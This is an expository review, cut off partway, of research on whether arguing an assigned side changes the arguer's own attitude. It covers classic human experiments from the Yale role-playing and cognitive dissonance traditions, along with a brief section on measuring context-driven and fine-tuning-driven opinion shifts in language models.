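# Self-persuasion after arguing an assigned side, in people and in language models

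## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A university student opposes a rise in tuition fees. A researcher tells her that a committee is considering a substantial increase and wants arguments on both sides, but already has enough against. He asks her to write only arguments in favour. She agrees, types three short paragraphs in five minutes, and then rates from 1 to 9 how far she agrees that the university should raise its fees next year. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, and psychologists have run versions of it since the 1950s. They are interested in her rating because, if she objects less than she did before, writing the essay may have changed her view, even though the only arguments she heard were her own.

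Festinger and Carlsmith opened *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959) by asking what happens to a person's private opinion when somebody gets him to say the opposite. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues studied a similar question in GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and reported that its ratings of Vladimir Putin moved towards the views in the essays it had just written about him. Research on models takes most of its vocabulary from the terms psychologists developed for people.

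### Attitudes, essays and choice

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, for or against. *The Psychology of Attitudes* (Eagly and Chaiken, 1993) defines the term and separates the inner tendency from the responses that express it. The student's opposition to higher fees is an inner tendency, and the number she picks on the scale is a stated evaluation, meaning the rating or opinion someone gives when asked. Experimenters can collect only stated evaluations and have to infer the attitude from them. The inference fails when she has a reason to pick a number that does not express her view, and an experiment can unintentionally give her one. In this report, a language model's "attitude" means only its stated evaluation, except where an argument is about what might lie behind it.

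Her essay is counter-attitudinal advocacy, meaning that she argues for a position she does not hold. The same three paragraphs from a classmate who wants higher fees would not count, so an experimenter has to know, or be able to assume, what the writers already think. Vaidis and colleagues surveyed students in advance and treated a topic as suitable only if the median student disagreed with the policy and thought it important, and at least 80% would rather write against it.

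Self-persuasion is a change in the arguer's own attitude caused by making the argument. The hard part is showing that the argument caused the change. If the student warms to the fee rise because she reads that week that the university may close her department for lack of money, her attitude has changed, but she has not persuaded herself. *Self-Generated Persuasion* (Briñol, McCaslin and Petty, 2012) distinguishes producing arguments to convince another person from producing them to convince oneself. The tuition essay is meant to convince others, since it goes to a committee.

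Induced compliance is an experimental method in which the researcher leads people to act against their attitude and then asks them what their attitude is. A polite request, a plausible committee and an experimenter waiting for a reply are usually enough to get the student to comply, without any threat. Older literature also calls the method "forced compliance". In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues keep that name for experiments that vary the payment, and use "induced compliance" for later ones that vary how free the participant is to refuse.

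Most of these experiments set out to test cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that inconsistent thoughts cause a discomfort that people reduce by changing one of them. Freedom to refuse matters in this theory because a student who was ordered to write an essay can explain it by the order, while one who believes she wrote it freely cannot. In the procedure of Vaidis and colleagues, the experimenter told some students that taking part was voluntary and "completely up to you", waited for their verbal agreement and had them sign a form. He told the others to begin without offering a choice. Researchers call these the high-choice and low-choice conditions.

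Perceived choice is the writer's belief that she was free to refuse or to pick the other side, whether or not she was. The belief is often only partly true, because the experimenter words the request in the hope that nearly everyone will agree. A student may also feel more or less free than the experimenter intended. In the high-choice condition, for example, she may feel that she cannot decently say no. Experimenters therefore also ask writers afterwards to rate how free they felt to decline.

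Demand characteristics are the cues from which a participant, or a model, can infer which answer the experimenter wants. They can change the stated evaluation without changing the attitude. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, included campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the setting, the experimenter and the procedure itself. He thought that volunteers want the study to succeed and adjust their behaviour accordingly, largely without realising it. If our student senses that the essay is supposed to soften her, she may tick 4 instead of 2 and think no better of the fee rise than before. Orne also described the opposite reaction, in which participants who find the expectation too obvious tend to overcorrect in an effort to be honest. Demand characteristics can therefore hide a real change as well as produce a false one, and in Orne's view no experiment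 is free of them.

### How an experiment detects a change

The most direct design is to measure the attitude before and after the essay and take the difference. But Orne pointed out that when an experimenter gives the same test twice with some treatment in between, "even the dullest college student" knows that a change is expected. A delay and unrelated questions or tasks reduce this problem somewhat. In most of the laboratories that worked with Vaidis and colleagues, students first answered the fee question at least a week before the essay, in a survey that also covered other student topics, and the essay was later presented as one of several small studies.

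In the other usual design, researchers measure attitudes only once, after the essay, and compare groups that wrote different essays. Participants are assigned to groups at random, so the groups should start out alike on average, and a gap between them afterwards suggests that the essays made the difference. Participants also can't guess the study's purpose from an earlier question. But the researchers don't observe any change directly. If students who wrote freely end at 4 and students who wrote under orders end at 3, the free writers may have become more favourable to the fee rise, or the others may have resented the order and turned further against it. Vaidis and colleagues considered the second explanation unlikely, but it was one of their reasons for combining the two designs, with several groups and a measurement before and after.

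Both designs need a comparison group that writes on an unrelated subject, to show how much attitudes change without advocacy. In an invented example, students who argue for the fee rise go from an average of 2.5 before the essay to 3.5 after it, while students who spend the same five minutes writing on another subject go from 2.5 to 2.9. Advocacy cannot explain the second group's increase of 0.4. Perhaps the news of the committee made a fee rise seem more normal, or the students may have given extreme answers the first time and, as usually happens after extreme answers, milder ones the next. The same cause presumably affected the students who argued for the fee rise, so only the remaining 0.6 of their one-point increase is evidence of self-persuasion.

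Students ordered to write the same essay would be a poor baseline because they have also argued against their own view. Comparing them with students who chose to write it isolates the effect of choice, but if both groups end with the same opinion, we cannot tell whether both groups' opinions shifted or neither did. Students who write *against* the fee rise would also be a poor baseline, because rehearsing an opinion may strengthen it. The gap between the two essay groups would then combine two opposite changes in opinion. Vaidis and colleagues therefore gave their third group a neutral task, which was to propose other topics for future committees to investigate.

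### Cohen's d

Experimenters use rating scales of very different lengths, and a shift of one point means more on a 5-point scale than on a 31-point one. Cohen's d removes the units. It is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, where the standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance of individual answers from the average of their group. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula for two separate groups:

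$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(n_1-1)\,SD_1^2 + (n_2-1)\,SD_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}}$$

Here *M* is a group's mean, *SD* its standard deviation and *n* the number of people in it. Suppose that 50 students argue for the fee rise, 50 write about library opening hours, and all of them then rate the fee rise from 1 to 7. The mean rating is 3.2 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, and the standard deviation is 1.2 in both. The pooled standard deviation is therefore also 1.2, so *d* = (3.2 − 2.6) / 1.2 = 0.5, or half a standard deviation.

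By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. The table below converts them to points on a 7-point scale, using the same spread of 1.2. The last column gives the chance that a randomly picked essay writer rates the fee rise higher than a randomly picked member of the library group, if the answers follow a bell curve.

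| Cohen's d | Difference in points | Chance that the essay writer's rating is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 71% |
| 2.0 | 2.40 | 92% |

A *d* of 0.2 is about the effect of one student in four moving up one point while the others do not move. With a *d* of 2.0, the average student who began at 2, clearly opposed, would end just past the midpoint of the scale.

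The size of *d* depends on the standard deviation as well as the shift. If the answers in each group hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same shift of 0.6 points gives a *d* of 2. This can happen with language models, because a hundred answers from one model can be far more alike than the answers of a hundred students. A very large *d* may then reflect uniform answers as much as a large shift. In before-and-after designs, some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which shrinks as the first and second ratings correlate more closely. With a correlation of 0.8, the 0.6-point shift in the tuition example gives a *d* of about 0.8 instead of 0.5, although the students' ratings changed by the same amount.

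### What lasts and what does not in a language model

A language model generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text that precedes it. The predictions depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. The weights stay fixed during a conversation. According to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, all of such a model's information about the world comes from either training or the current context.

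The context window is the text that a model can use when it produces its next words. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the model's earlier replies are included in its input with every new message. The student remembers her essay more or less well when she reaches the rating scale, but a model that has written the same essay and gets the same question has the essay word for word in its input and computes the rating partly from it.

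A fresh context is a new conversation that contains none of the earlier text. If a researcher opens one and asks the same model about tuition fees, the essay cannot affect the answer, because it left no trace in the weights or the input. In commercial products, a new chat is not always a fresh context. Anthropic's tutorial, for example, describes a memory feature in which Claude writes notes in one conversation and the software adds them to the start of the next.

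By starting a fresh context, researchers can return a model to its exact state before the essay, which no psychologist can do with a student. They can put the question to the same model with the essay in the context window, without it, or with someone else's essay in its place, and repeat each version hundreds of times. The model has no memory of an earlier test, so asking twice doesn't give it the cue that worried Orne, but other cues remain. For example, a request for an essay in favour of higher fees, followed immediately by a question about higher fees, may suggest which answer the person asking would like.

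Fine-tuning alters the model's weights. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes it as further training of an already trained model on additional data, after which the model mimics the patterns in that data. The effects carry over to every later conversation, including those in a fresh context. Writing one essay is not fine-tuning, but training a model on ten thousand essays in favour of higher fees is, and it might change the model's answers even in conversations that contain no essay.

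"Did the model change its mind?" is therefore at least two questions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) offers a notation that helps to separate them. Write *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) for the probability that a model gives response *y* to question *x* after context *c*, and ∅ for an empty context. The paper defines a shift in stated belief as the change

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, c).$$

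The model's weights are the same before and after it argues its assigned side, and only the text in its context window differs. Any shift in its stated view therefore ends when that text is removed. The shift may also occur without persuasion, through what Lehr and colleagues call a context window effect. A model that predicts text from earlier text may tend to follow favourable text with more favourable text.

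The other question compares two sets of weights, θ before fine-tuning and θ′ after it, with the context empty both times:

$$p_{\theta}(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p_{\theta'}(y \mid x, \varnothing).$$

The two questions can have different answers. A model could stay close to its own essay throughout one conversation and answer exactly as before in the next. Fine-tuning could also shift its answers in every new context, even with no essay there to be consistent with. Both formulas describe stated evaluations, so a change in ratings does not establish whether a model has anything that corresponds to the inner tendency in Eagly and Chaiken's definition.

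## Role-playing experiments at Yale, 1954 to 1968

Irving Janis and Bert King, two psychologists at Yale, had noticed that debaters who had to take a position they disagreed with often came to agree with it. They also knew of a 1921 report by G. C. Myers that a public-speaking course in the army had improved soldiers' morale. Neither observation shows that speaking caused the change. A debater who prepares the other side's case also encounters arguments he would otherwise have missed, and these might persuade him just as well if he kept silent. Janis and King therefore exposed speakers and silent participants to the same arguments in the experiment they published in 1954.

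Joseph (1970), in *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude*, describes an experiment by Janis and King. About a month before the session, students estimated how many commercial cinemas would still be in business three years later, how plentiful meat would be that year, and how soon medicine would find a cure for the common cold. In the session, a student argued for a particular answer from a prepared outline while others listened. Janis and King then asked for the estimates again and compared how much speakers and listeners had changed theirs. Speakers changed their estimates significantly more on cinemas and meat. On the common cold, the two groups changed about equally, although speaking tended to make those who had changed their estimates more confident in the new ones.

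All three questions ask for forecasts, so the experiment measured beliefs about facts rather than attitudes for or against something. Students presumably also had little reason to defend their first guess about the meat supply.

The result for the common cold did not fit the idea that saying the arguments aloud is enough to persuade a speaker, since that should have worked on all three topics. Janis and King considered that speakers might pay closer attention than listeners, be pleased with their own performance, or improvise by adding their own points to the outline. The amount of improvisation can vary by topic, because a speaker who can think of nothing to add about the common cold only recites the outline. But he may also be less pleased with his talk. To separate these two explanations, the researchers needed a task that people would do without improvising and still be pleased with their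 performance.

### Improvising, reading aloud and reading silently

In their second experiment, published in 1956, King and Janis gave three equivalent groups the same script, which warned them that the armed forces would soon draft them and keep them a year longer than current draftees. One group read it silently. Another read it aloud, with the emphasis solely on execution and manner of delivery, according to Festinger and Carlsmith. The third group read it silently and then gave an improvised talk.

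The people who read aloud were much more satisfied with their performance than the improvisers, but only the improvisers accepted the message significantly more afterward. This counts against the idea that satisfaction caused the change, because the most satisfied group should then have changed the most.

King and Janis's experiment is weaker evidence that improvisation caused the change in opinion. The improvisers read the script and then spent more time putting it into their own words, so they went through the material twice, and more thoroughly than someone concentrating on delivery. King and Janis suggested another possibility, that improvising might weaken the internal objections people normally raise to a persuasive message. Festinger and Carlsmith accepted that opinions had changed in both experiments but judged the evidence for the Yale explanation "not altogether conclusive".

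Other researchers soon tried the method on subjects people felt more strongly about. In Frances Culbertson's 1957 study, some participants acted in a short drama about Black families moving into a community's housing areas, while others watched. The actors in each of the three roles proposed a different theme for an educational programme, and all three themes favoured integration. Seven to ten days later, the actors' attitudes towards integrated housing and towards Black people in general had changed more than the observers' had.

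O. J. Harvey and G. D. Beverly (1961) ran their experiment at a small college affiliated with the Church of Christ, where they could assume that students disapproved of alcohol. They presented the students with a speech that favoured selling alcohol under narrow conditions. About half of the students then privately wrote the best arguments they could in favour of alcohol, and their attitudes changed more than those of the students who only received the speech. Of these early experiments, this one comes closest to counter-attitudinal advocacy in the sense used here. However, the comparison group answered the attitude questions straight after the speech, so they had less time to think about the subject.

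### What might change the arguer's mind

Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, listed five explanations for the power of role-playing, then the usual name for presenting a view one does not hold. He traced four of them to *Communication and Persuasion*, a 1953 book that Janis wrote with Carl Hovland and Harold Kelley. The fifth was cognitive dissonance.

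Biased scanning became the best known of the Yale explanations. On this account, a student who agrees to write in favour of higher tuition fees has a temporary motive to look for reasons on that side. She searches her memory and invents reasons where memory fails, perhaps thinking of the overcrowded laboratory and the lecturer who left for a better salary. Then she considers whether these reasons are good. When she finally rates the fee rise, the considerations freshest in her mind mostly support it. Alan Elms and Janis argued in 1965 that both the search and the appraisal were necessary, so a writer who finds ten arguments but regards each with resentment or suspicion should not be persuaded.

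A second explanation is that people accept an argument more readily when they think it is their own. The student should then find the point about the lecturer's salary more convincing than if she had read it in a leaflet. A third explanation, which Greenwald called hand-tailoring, is that the student knows which considerations she finds persuasive and can build a case that fits her existing beliefs better than a stranger's would. Such a case might persuade her even if she forgot that she had written it, whereas the second explanation depends on her recognising it as hers. Greenwald's remaining hypothesis, selective learning, is that an advocate notices and remembers the arguments for her side better than those against it.

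Greenwald and Albert (1968) studied how well people accept and recall arguments they have improvised. Greenwald cites the study as evidence that people are more likely to accept a case they have argued than one they have passively received. They might do so because they recognise the argument as their own or because it suits their beliefs. Both are usually true of an improvised argument, so greater acceptance alone cannot settle which explanation is correct.

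In his 1969 paper, Greenwald tested whether being assigned a side changes how people judge arguments before they have produced any themselves. Fifty students at Ohio State University said whether they thought college education should be general or specialised, and then learned which side they would have to support in an essay. Next they judged ten one-sentence statements, five for each side, as valid or invalid, and were told to ignore whether a statement supported their assigned position. At the end they gave their opinion again, without ever having written the essay.

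Greenwald combined the judgements into an index from −10 to +10, with higher scores for accepting the case for specialised education and rejecting the case against it. The gap between the two camps was 7.95 points among students who expected to defend their own view, because each camp accepted its own arguments and rejected the others. The gap was 1.70 points, too small to distinguish from chance, among students who expected to argue against their own view. It was 5.44 points among another 48 students who judged the same statements without expecting to write an essay. This suggests that people ordinarily favour their own side, and that expecting to argue the other side removed most of that tendency.

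Greenwald concluded that "biased scanning" was a poor name because people about to argue against their own view judged arguments evenly, while those about to defend their own view rejected good arguments and accepted weak ones. His objection applies to how people judge arguments, but their search for arguments can still be one-sided, since an advocate has little reason to look for points that hurt her case.

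Opinions also differed at the end, on a scale from 0 (general education) to 20 (specialised education):

| Students' first preference | No essay expected | Expected to defend own side | Expected to argue the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| General education | 7.57 | 6.87 | 10.15 |
| Specialised education | 13.32 | 14.08 | 13.10 |

Averaged over the two rows, students assigned the specialised side ended 2.1 points above those assigned the general side, a Cohen's d of about 0.6. Part of this difference came from students who expected to defend their own side, who were slightly more extreme than students with no essay to write. Nearly all the movement towards the opposing side came from students who had first preferred general education. Greenwald recruited the students in the "no essay" column after the main experiment, so comparisons with them are less reliable than comparisons between his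 randomly assigned groups. In his preliminary experiment, with 66 students, the difference seemed to come mainly from people becoming more extreme in their own view.

No one in these experiments had written anything, so the result cannot easily be explained by people writing their own arguments or by those arguments fitting their beliefs. Greenwald thought that both might still contribute when people do write or speak, and he could not rule out that some students had silently rehearsed their essays. Demand characteristics were another concern, because the instructions in the preliminary experiment asked students to consider how relevant each statement was to their writing task, which may have revealed what he was looking for. When he rewrote the instructions to encourage objective judgement, the effect of the assignment shrank but did not disappear.

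He suspected that this even-handedness might apply only to new information, for which people have no ready answer. Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, reports a result from Greenwald's experiments that fits this suspicion. When students encountered the opposing arguments just before they received the assignment, the assignment no longer made their judgements more even, presumably because they had already judged the arguments in the usual partisan way.

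### Who asks for the argument

If people are persuaded by their own arguments only when they appraise them with an open mind, it should matter who wants the arguments and why. Janis and J. B. Gilmore tested this in 1965. A stranger visited 64 male students in their dormitory rooms and introduced himself as a pollster for a private research company. Some students argued an assigned side, while others only received the same instructions and information. The experimenters varied the payment and whether the project's sponsor was blatantly commercial or concerned with public welfare.

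Students changed their attitudes more after arguing for the public-welfare sponsor than for the commercial one. The Yale researchers had predicted this from what they called incentive theory, which holds that suspicion of a sponsor interferes with how people appraise the arguments. Dissonance theory predicts the opposite, because an objectionable sponsor gives people less justification for what they have said. However, the experiment divided the students among eight combinations of conditions, with only about eight students in each.

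Elms and Janis used a more provocative subject in their experiment the same year. They asked 125 American college students to consider a proposal, supposedly from the Soviet Union, to let American students spend all four years of college in Russia. Students who had to invent arguments for the proposal accepted it most when the US government appeared to sponsor the task and the payment was large. When the Soviet Union appeared to be the sponsor, inventing arguments did not increase acceptance.

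This supports the prediction about sponsors but gives little support to the proposed mechanism. If trusting the sponsor had led students to search harder for favourable arguments, their essays should have been better, but Elms and Janis found no evidence that they were. They left open how the favourable conditions had produced more change. Jack Brehm, a dissonance theorist, replied that students who agreed to write for an objectionable sponsor might have responded by strengthening their original view. Students who approved of a sponsor may also have rated its proposal more favourably out of politeness.

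### Later tests of improvisation

Attempts to repeat the 1956 result failed. In 1957, J. C. Stanley and H. J. Klausmeier found no benefit from improvising, even when they analysed participants separately by age, sex and initial opinion. In a 1962 experiment by M. J. Jansen and L. M. Stolurow, people who improvised changed their attitudes significantly less than people who imitated someone else's improvisation. Charles Greenbaum found no relation between improvisation and attitude change, and suspected that pressures in the experimental situation had contaminated the earlier findings.

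Philip Zimbardo (1965) also failed to find the effect of improvisation, and proposed studying effort instead. He varied the difficulty of the task by playing participants' voices back to them with a longer or shorter delay, which interferes with speaking. Those who had the harder task changed their opinions more. Thinking up arguments also takes effort, so effort could have produced some of the opinion change that King and Janis attributed to improvisation.

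Little tested another explanation, that a person busy making a case has no attention left for objections. In an earlier experiment by Osterhouse and Brock (1970), people listened to a message favouring a tuition increase while calling out a sequence of flashing lights. The distracted listeners thought of fewer counterarguments and were more favourable to the increase. Little expected improvising to have the same effect, and compared people who improvised a speech or a letter against their own view with people who only read the material. The improvisers tended to produce more counterarguments than the readers, and overall their attitudes did not change more.

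Improvising a letter changed attitudes more than reading did in one condition of Little's second experiment, where he told people to think of counterarguments. The two groups came up with similar numbers of counterarguments, so fewer objections cannot explain the difference. Partly because of the sponsorship experiments, Little thought that improvisation may have an advantage only when the source of the request seems benign.

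The importance of the issue may also matter. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, found that improvised role-playing changed attitudes more than passive exposure did only on an issue of high importance. This fits poorly with the 1954 experiment, in which talking made a difference on the number of cinemas and the supply of meat, issues of little concern to most students. More experiments, including Culbertson's and Harvey and Beverly's, support the broader of the two Yale claims, that active participants change more than passive ones. The claim that they must invent their own arguments rests largely on the 1956 experiment and a few later results that appeared only under particular conditions.

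### How long the change lasts

Most of these researchers measured opinions minutes after the talk or essay, but Janis and Leon Mann followed their participants for longer. In 1965 they recruited 26 women aged 18 to 23 for a study of smoking, without telling them that it had anything to do with changing their habits. Fourteen of them played a patient who learns that she has lung cancer. They acted five scenes, including a soliloquy in the waiting room, the moment of diagnosis and another soliloquy while the doctor telephones for a hospital bed. The other 12 listened to a recording of such a session. The performers reported far more fear than the listeners, and their attitudes and smoking habits changed markedly more.

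Mann and Janis interviewed the women again over the next eighteen months and published the results in 1968. The performers consistently reported smoking less than the listeners. During that time the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking became widely known, and smoking fell further in both groups. Among women who had neither performed nor listened, it fell only temporarily. Nancy Streltzer and Glen Koch (1968) found a similar difference in attitudes and habits between twenty performers and ten controls.

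These are the most durable effects in the early literature, though the groups were small and the women reported their own smoking. The task also differed from the tuition essay, because the women imagined a frightening event happening to them and were not asked to argue for anything. Mann compared the two kinds of task in 1967 with 64 men and women. Some played the cancer patient, some played a tobacco addict whom a doctor shames for smoking, and some argued why smokers should quit. Playing the patient greatly increased people's desire to change their smoking, while arguing the case had little effect. The number of cigarettes people later reported smoking did not differ significantly between those who played the patient and either of the other groups.

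Arguing can have some lasting effect even without the hospital scenes. In a 1966 experiment by Elms, smokers either played a non-smoker persuading others to quit or listened to someone else play the part. Attitudes changed in both groups, and the change was still present at a delayed test. Among men, the delayed change correlated with scores on a test of how vividly they could imagine themselves in another person's position, at 0.69 for those who argued and 0.18 for those who listened. Elms tried several personality measures and only this one gave a significant correlation for men, so the result may be partly due to chance.

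Festinger (1964), in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, found that psychologists had hardly studied whether a changed opinion leads to changed behaviour. After a long search he located only three relevant studies of persuasion, and none showed that it did. In one, mothers read a pamphlet that urged them to delay toilet training until the child was two. Among those who had begun training within a year, the pamphlet had at first raised the age they recommended by 2.3 months, and much of this change remained after six months. Yet these mothers began training only 1.2 months later than they had originally recommended, compared with 2.0 months later for mothers who had never seen the pamphlet.

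In one of the other two studies, factory foremen came out of a two-week course believing more strongly in trust and consideration, but treated their workers no better than untrained foremen did. The other compared three lectures on dental care, and the lecture that worried pupils most led the fewest of them to adopt the recommended practices. Nobody in these studies argued for an assigned position, although the foremen's course included some role-playing. Festinger's finding therefore bears on self-persuasion only indirectly. It is a reason not to assume that people whose ratings change will also behave differently.

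He suggested, without data, that an opinion changed by a single message is unstable because the person returns to the surroundings that produced the old opinion. Those surroundings will produce it again unless something in them has also changed. The Surgeon General's report may have helped the smokers who played cancer patients by giving them new reasons to keep their changed view. But the listeners had the same report and still smoked more than the role-players, so it cannot explain the whole difference.

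Seymour Lieberman's 1956 factory study fits Festinger's suggestion well. Lieberman surveyed 2,354 workers about management and the union, and returned a little over a year later, when 23 of them had become foremen and 35 had become union stewards. The two groups' views had not differed noticeably at first, but the foremen now leaned towards management and the stewards towards the union. Each group had spent months in a job that called for its new views every day. When some of the foremen lost their posts and went back to the shop floor, they tended to return to their earlier opinions.

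## Payment and choice in counter-attitudinal essays, 1959 to 1967

The Yale researchers studied what advocates think about while they argue. Leon Festinger was more interested in what happens afterwards, when advocates know they have said something they do not believe. He set out his theory of cognitive dissonance in a 1957 book. Two years later, he and James Carlsmith tested a surprising prediction of the theory, that people paid less for saying something untrue will come to believe it more.

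### Why a small reward should persuade more

Festinger and Carlsmith reached the prediction in four steps, which apply to someone who privately believes X and has publicly said the opposite:

1. He knows what he believes and he knows what he said, and these two pieces of knowledge do not fit together. The misfit is dissonance, and he will try to reduce it.
2. Any reason he had for saying it, such as a payment or a threat, fits with his having said it. The more such reasons he has, and the more important they are, the less dissonance he has overall.
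3. He can reduce the dissonance by changing his private opinion to match his statement.
4. His opinion should therefore change most when the reward was only just enough to make him speak.

Festinger wrote in *Scientific American* in 1962 that a person can reduce dissonance by changing his behaviour or even distorting his perception of the facts, as well as by changing his opinion. But a statement he has already made in front of a witness is hard to undo, so his opinion is easier to change.

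Festinger and Carlsmith also wrote the second step as a ratio. If *D* is the sum of everything that conflicts with the statement and *C* the sum of everything that supports having made it, the total dissonance depends on

$$\frac{D}{D+C}.$$

Suppose a man's real opinion has a weight of 6 against his statement, and his wish to help the experimenter has a weight of 2 in its favour. With a small payment worth 1, his dissonance is 6/(6+2+1), or 0.67. With a large payment worth 10, it is 6/(6+2+10), or 0.33, so he has half as much dissonance to reduce. These weights are invented and nobody can measure the real ones, and the formula predicts only the direction of the effect.

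Most psychologists of the time would have expected the reverse. According to reinforcement theory, reward strengthens whatever it follows, and according to the Yale account, a better-paid advocate has more reason to think up good arguments. Herbert Kelman had already found a conflicting result in 1953, with less opinion change after a large reward than after a smaller one. But more of his participants made the requested statement when the reward was larger, so the groups he compared contained different kinds of people. Festinger and Carlsmith therefore needed a request that nearly everybody would accept for either payment.

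### The one-dollar lie

Seventy-one male students at Stanford signed up for a two-hour experiment on "Measures of Performance". Each spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of twelve spools with one hand, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes, but the hour's only purpose was to give every student the same dull experience.

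The experimenter then put the stopwatch away and falsely said that he was comparing students who came to the tasks with no introduction and students who first heard that the tasks were fun. A hired assistant, posing as someone who had just finished, normally gave the introduction. Acting embarrassed, the experimenter said that the assistant had just phoned to cancel and that the next participant was already waiting. He asked the student to take over, and offered some students one dollar and others twenty, which would be more than two hundred today. The money also covered being on call in future.

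The supposed next participant was an undergraduate working for the experimenters. She let the student praise the tasks, then said that a friend had found the experiment boring and had told her to get out of it. Most students assured her that it was very interesting. The experimenters secretly taped the conversation. Twenty students in a control group did the same dull tasks but did not meet her or lie about them.

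Finally, each student saw an interviewer who did not know which group he belonged to. The course instructor had announced weeks earlier that the department was interviewing students in order to improve its experiments, so the questions seemed to have nothing to do with the lie. The averages that Festinger and Carlsmith reported, with 20 students in each group, were:

| Question | Scale | No lie | One dollar | Twenty dollars |
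|---|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? | −5 to +5 | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Would you take part in a similar experiment? | −5 to +5 | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |
| How scientifically important was it? | 0 to 10 | 5.60 | 6.45 | 5.18 |
| How much did you learn about your own ability? | 0 to 10 | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.15 |

The one-dollar group rated the tasks 1.80 points more enjoyable than the control group did and 1.40 points more enjoyable than the twenty-dollar group did. The published test statistics imply a Cohen's d of about 0.8 for the first difference and 0.7 for the second. If payment had made no difference, a gap as large as the second would occur about 3% of the time. Students who lied for twenty dollars rated the tasks about the same as students who had not lied.

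The other three questions gave no clear effect. Willingness to return followed the same pattern as enjoyment, but the answers varied more and the differences could be due to chance. Ratings of the study's scientific importance showed a weak trend in the same direction, perhaps because a student can also excuse a lie by deciding that it served an important study. Festinger and Carlsmith expected no difference in how much students thought they had learned, since nothing the students told the woman concerned learning, and they found none.

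They also checked the Yale explanation. If the one-dollar students had made a better case, the quality of their own arguments might have persuaded them. Two raters who did not know what each student was paid scored transcripts of the conversations, and the twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on all five measures, including persuasiveness (5.50 against 4.79 out of 10). This makes it unlikely that the one-dollar students improvised more aloud, but the transcripts don't record what they said to themselves on the way to the interview.

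The experiment's fame has tended to hide its weaknesses. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 of the 71 students. Five suspected the purpose of the payment, three refused to be hired, two told the woman the truth, and one asked for her telephone number so that he could explain everything later. Each exclusion had a sensible reason, but seven of the 11 students came from the one-dollar group. That group lost about a quarter of its members, while the twenty-dollar group lost about a sixth. Some of the excluded students were presumably those least able to convince themselves that turning pegs was fun.

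Heino (2016), in *The legacy of social psychology*, calculated that a study of this size had only a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.64, which is already large for psychology. He estimated that the main result should make a reader who began undecided about 75% confident that the effect is real. He also pointed out that a quarter of the averages in the table are impossible if every answer was a whole number. Twenty such answers must average to a multiple of 0.05, and 3.08, 5.18 and −0.62 do not fit. However, none of the three is in the row on enjoyment, and one student giving a half-point answer in each case would explain them.

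A larger limitation for this report is that the students lied about an hour of their own experience rather than arguing for a policy. The person they lied to also seemed about to act on what they said. By contrast, a student deceives no one by writing one-sided arguments for a tuition committee that has asked for them.

### From the lie to the essay

Arthur Cohen tested the prediction with essays in an experiment published in *Explorations in Cognitive Dissonance* (1962), his book with Jack Brehm. The New Haven police had recently put down a disturbance among Yale students, and student opinion was strongly against the police. Cohen offered students between 50 cents and ten dollars to write the most forceful essay they could on why the police had been justified. The students then rated the police action from 1 (not justified at all) to 7 (completely justified). The average rating fell as the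 payment rose, from 4.54 for 50 cents to 3.47 for one dollar, 3.08 for five dollars and 2.32 for ten dollars. Students who wrote no essay averaged 2.70.

A steady fall across four payments is harder to dismiss as luck than a difference between two. Cohen also used an opinion that students cared about, unlike their opinion of the pegs. In the same book, Brehm and Cohen revised the theory. According to Buttlar and colleagues, that revision and the experiments that followed made choice a condition for dissonance, which narrowed Festinger's much broader original version.

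Milton Rosenberg thought that Cohen's students had been protecting their reputations. In *When dissonance fails*, Rosenberg (1965) called this evaluation apprehension, a participant's worry about what the psychologist will conclude about him. Ten dollars was a strangely large sum for a few minutes' writing. A student might well suspect that the real test was whether he would change his opinion for money, and condemn the police as firmly as before to show that he would not. Fifty cents would arouse no such suspicion. On this account, the large payment stopped students from admitting that their opinions had changed, and the small payment did not create extra change.

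Rosenberg's evaluation apprehension resembles the demand characteristics that Orne described, except that the volunteer's main wish is to look like a person of integrity rather than to see the study succeed. A volunteer with this motive may spoil the study to make a good impression.

To remedy this, Rosenberg had one experimenter pay for the essay and another, apparently unconnected with the first, ask for the opinion. At Ohio State University, he ran an altered version of Cohen's experiment in which students wrote in favour of keeping the university's football team out of the Rose Bowl, a very unpopular idea. This time, the more students were paid, the further their attitudes moved towards the position they had argued, and a related attitude showed the same effect. This result was consistent with the incentive theory of Janis and his colleagues.

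Rosenberg's criticism applies less to the Stanford experiment, in which the interviewer was a separate person who did not know what the student had been offered. The separation was imperfect, since the experimenter walked each student to the interviewer's door, and five students connected the payment with the purpose of the study. But Rosenberg had changed more than who asked for opinions, and one of the other changes turned out to matter.

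### Small payments with choice, large payments without it

Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones, at Duke University, noticed that Rosenberg's students had agreed to help the second experimenter before they knew what he wanted or what he would pay, so they had little left to decide when they heard the terms. In *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude in attitude change* (1967), the three psychologists proposed that dissonance arises only if a person can still refuse once he knows about the incentive. If he learns of the money after he has committed, it should act as an ordinary reward.

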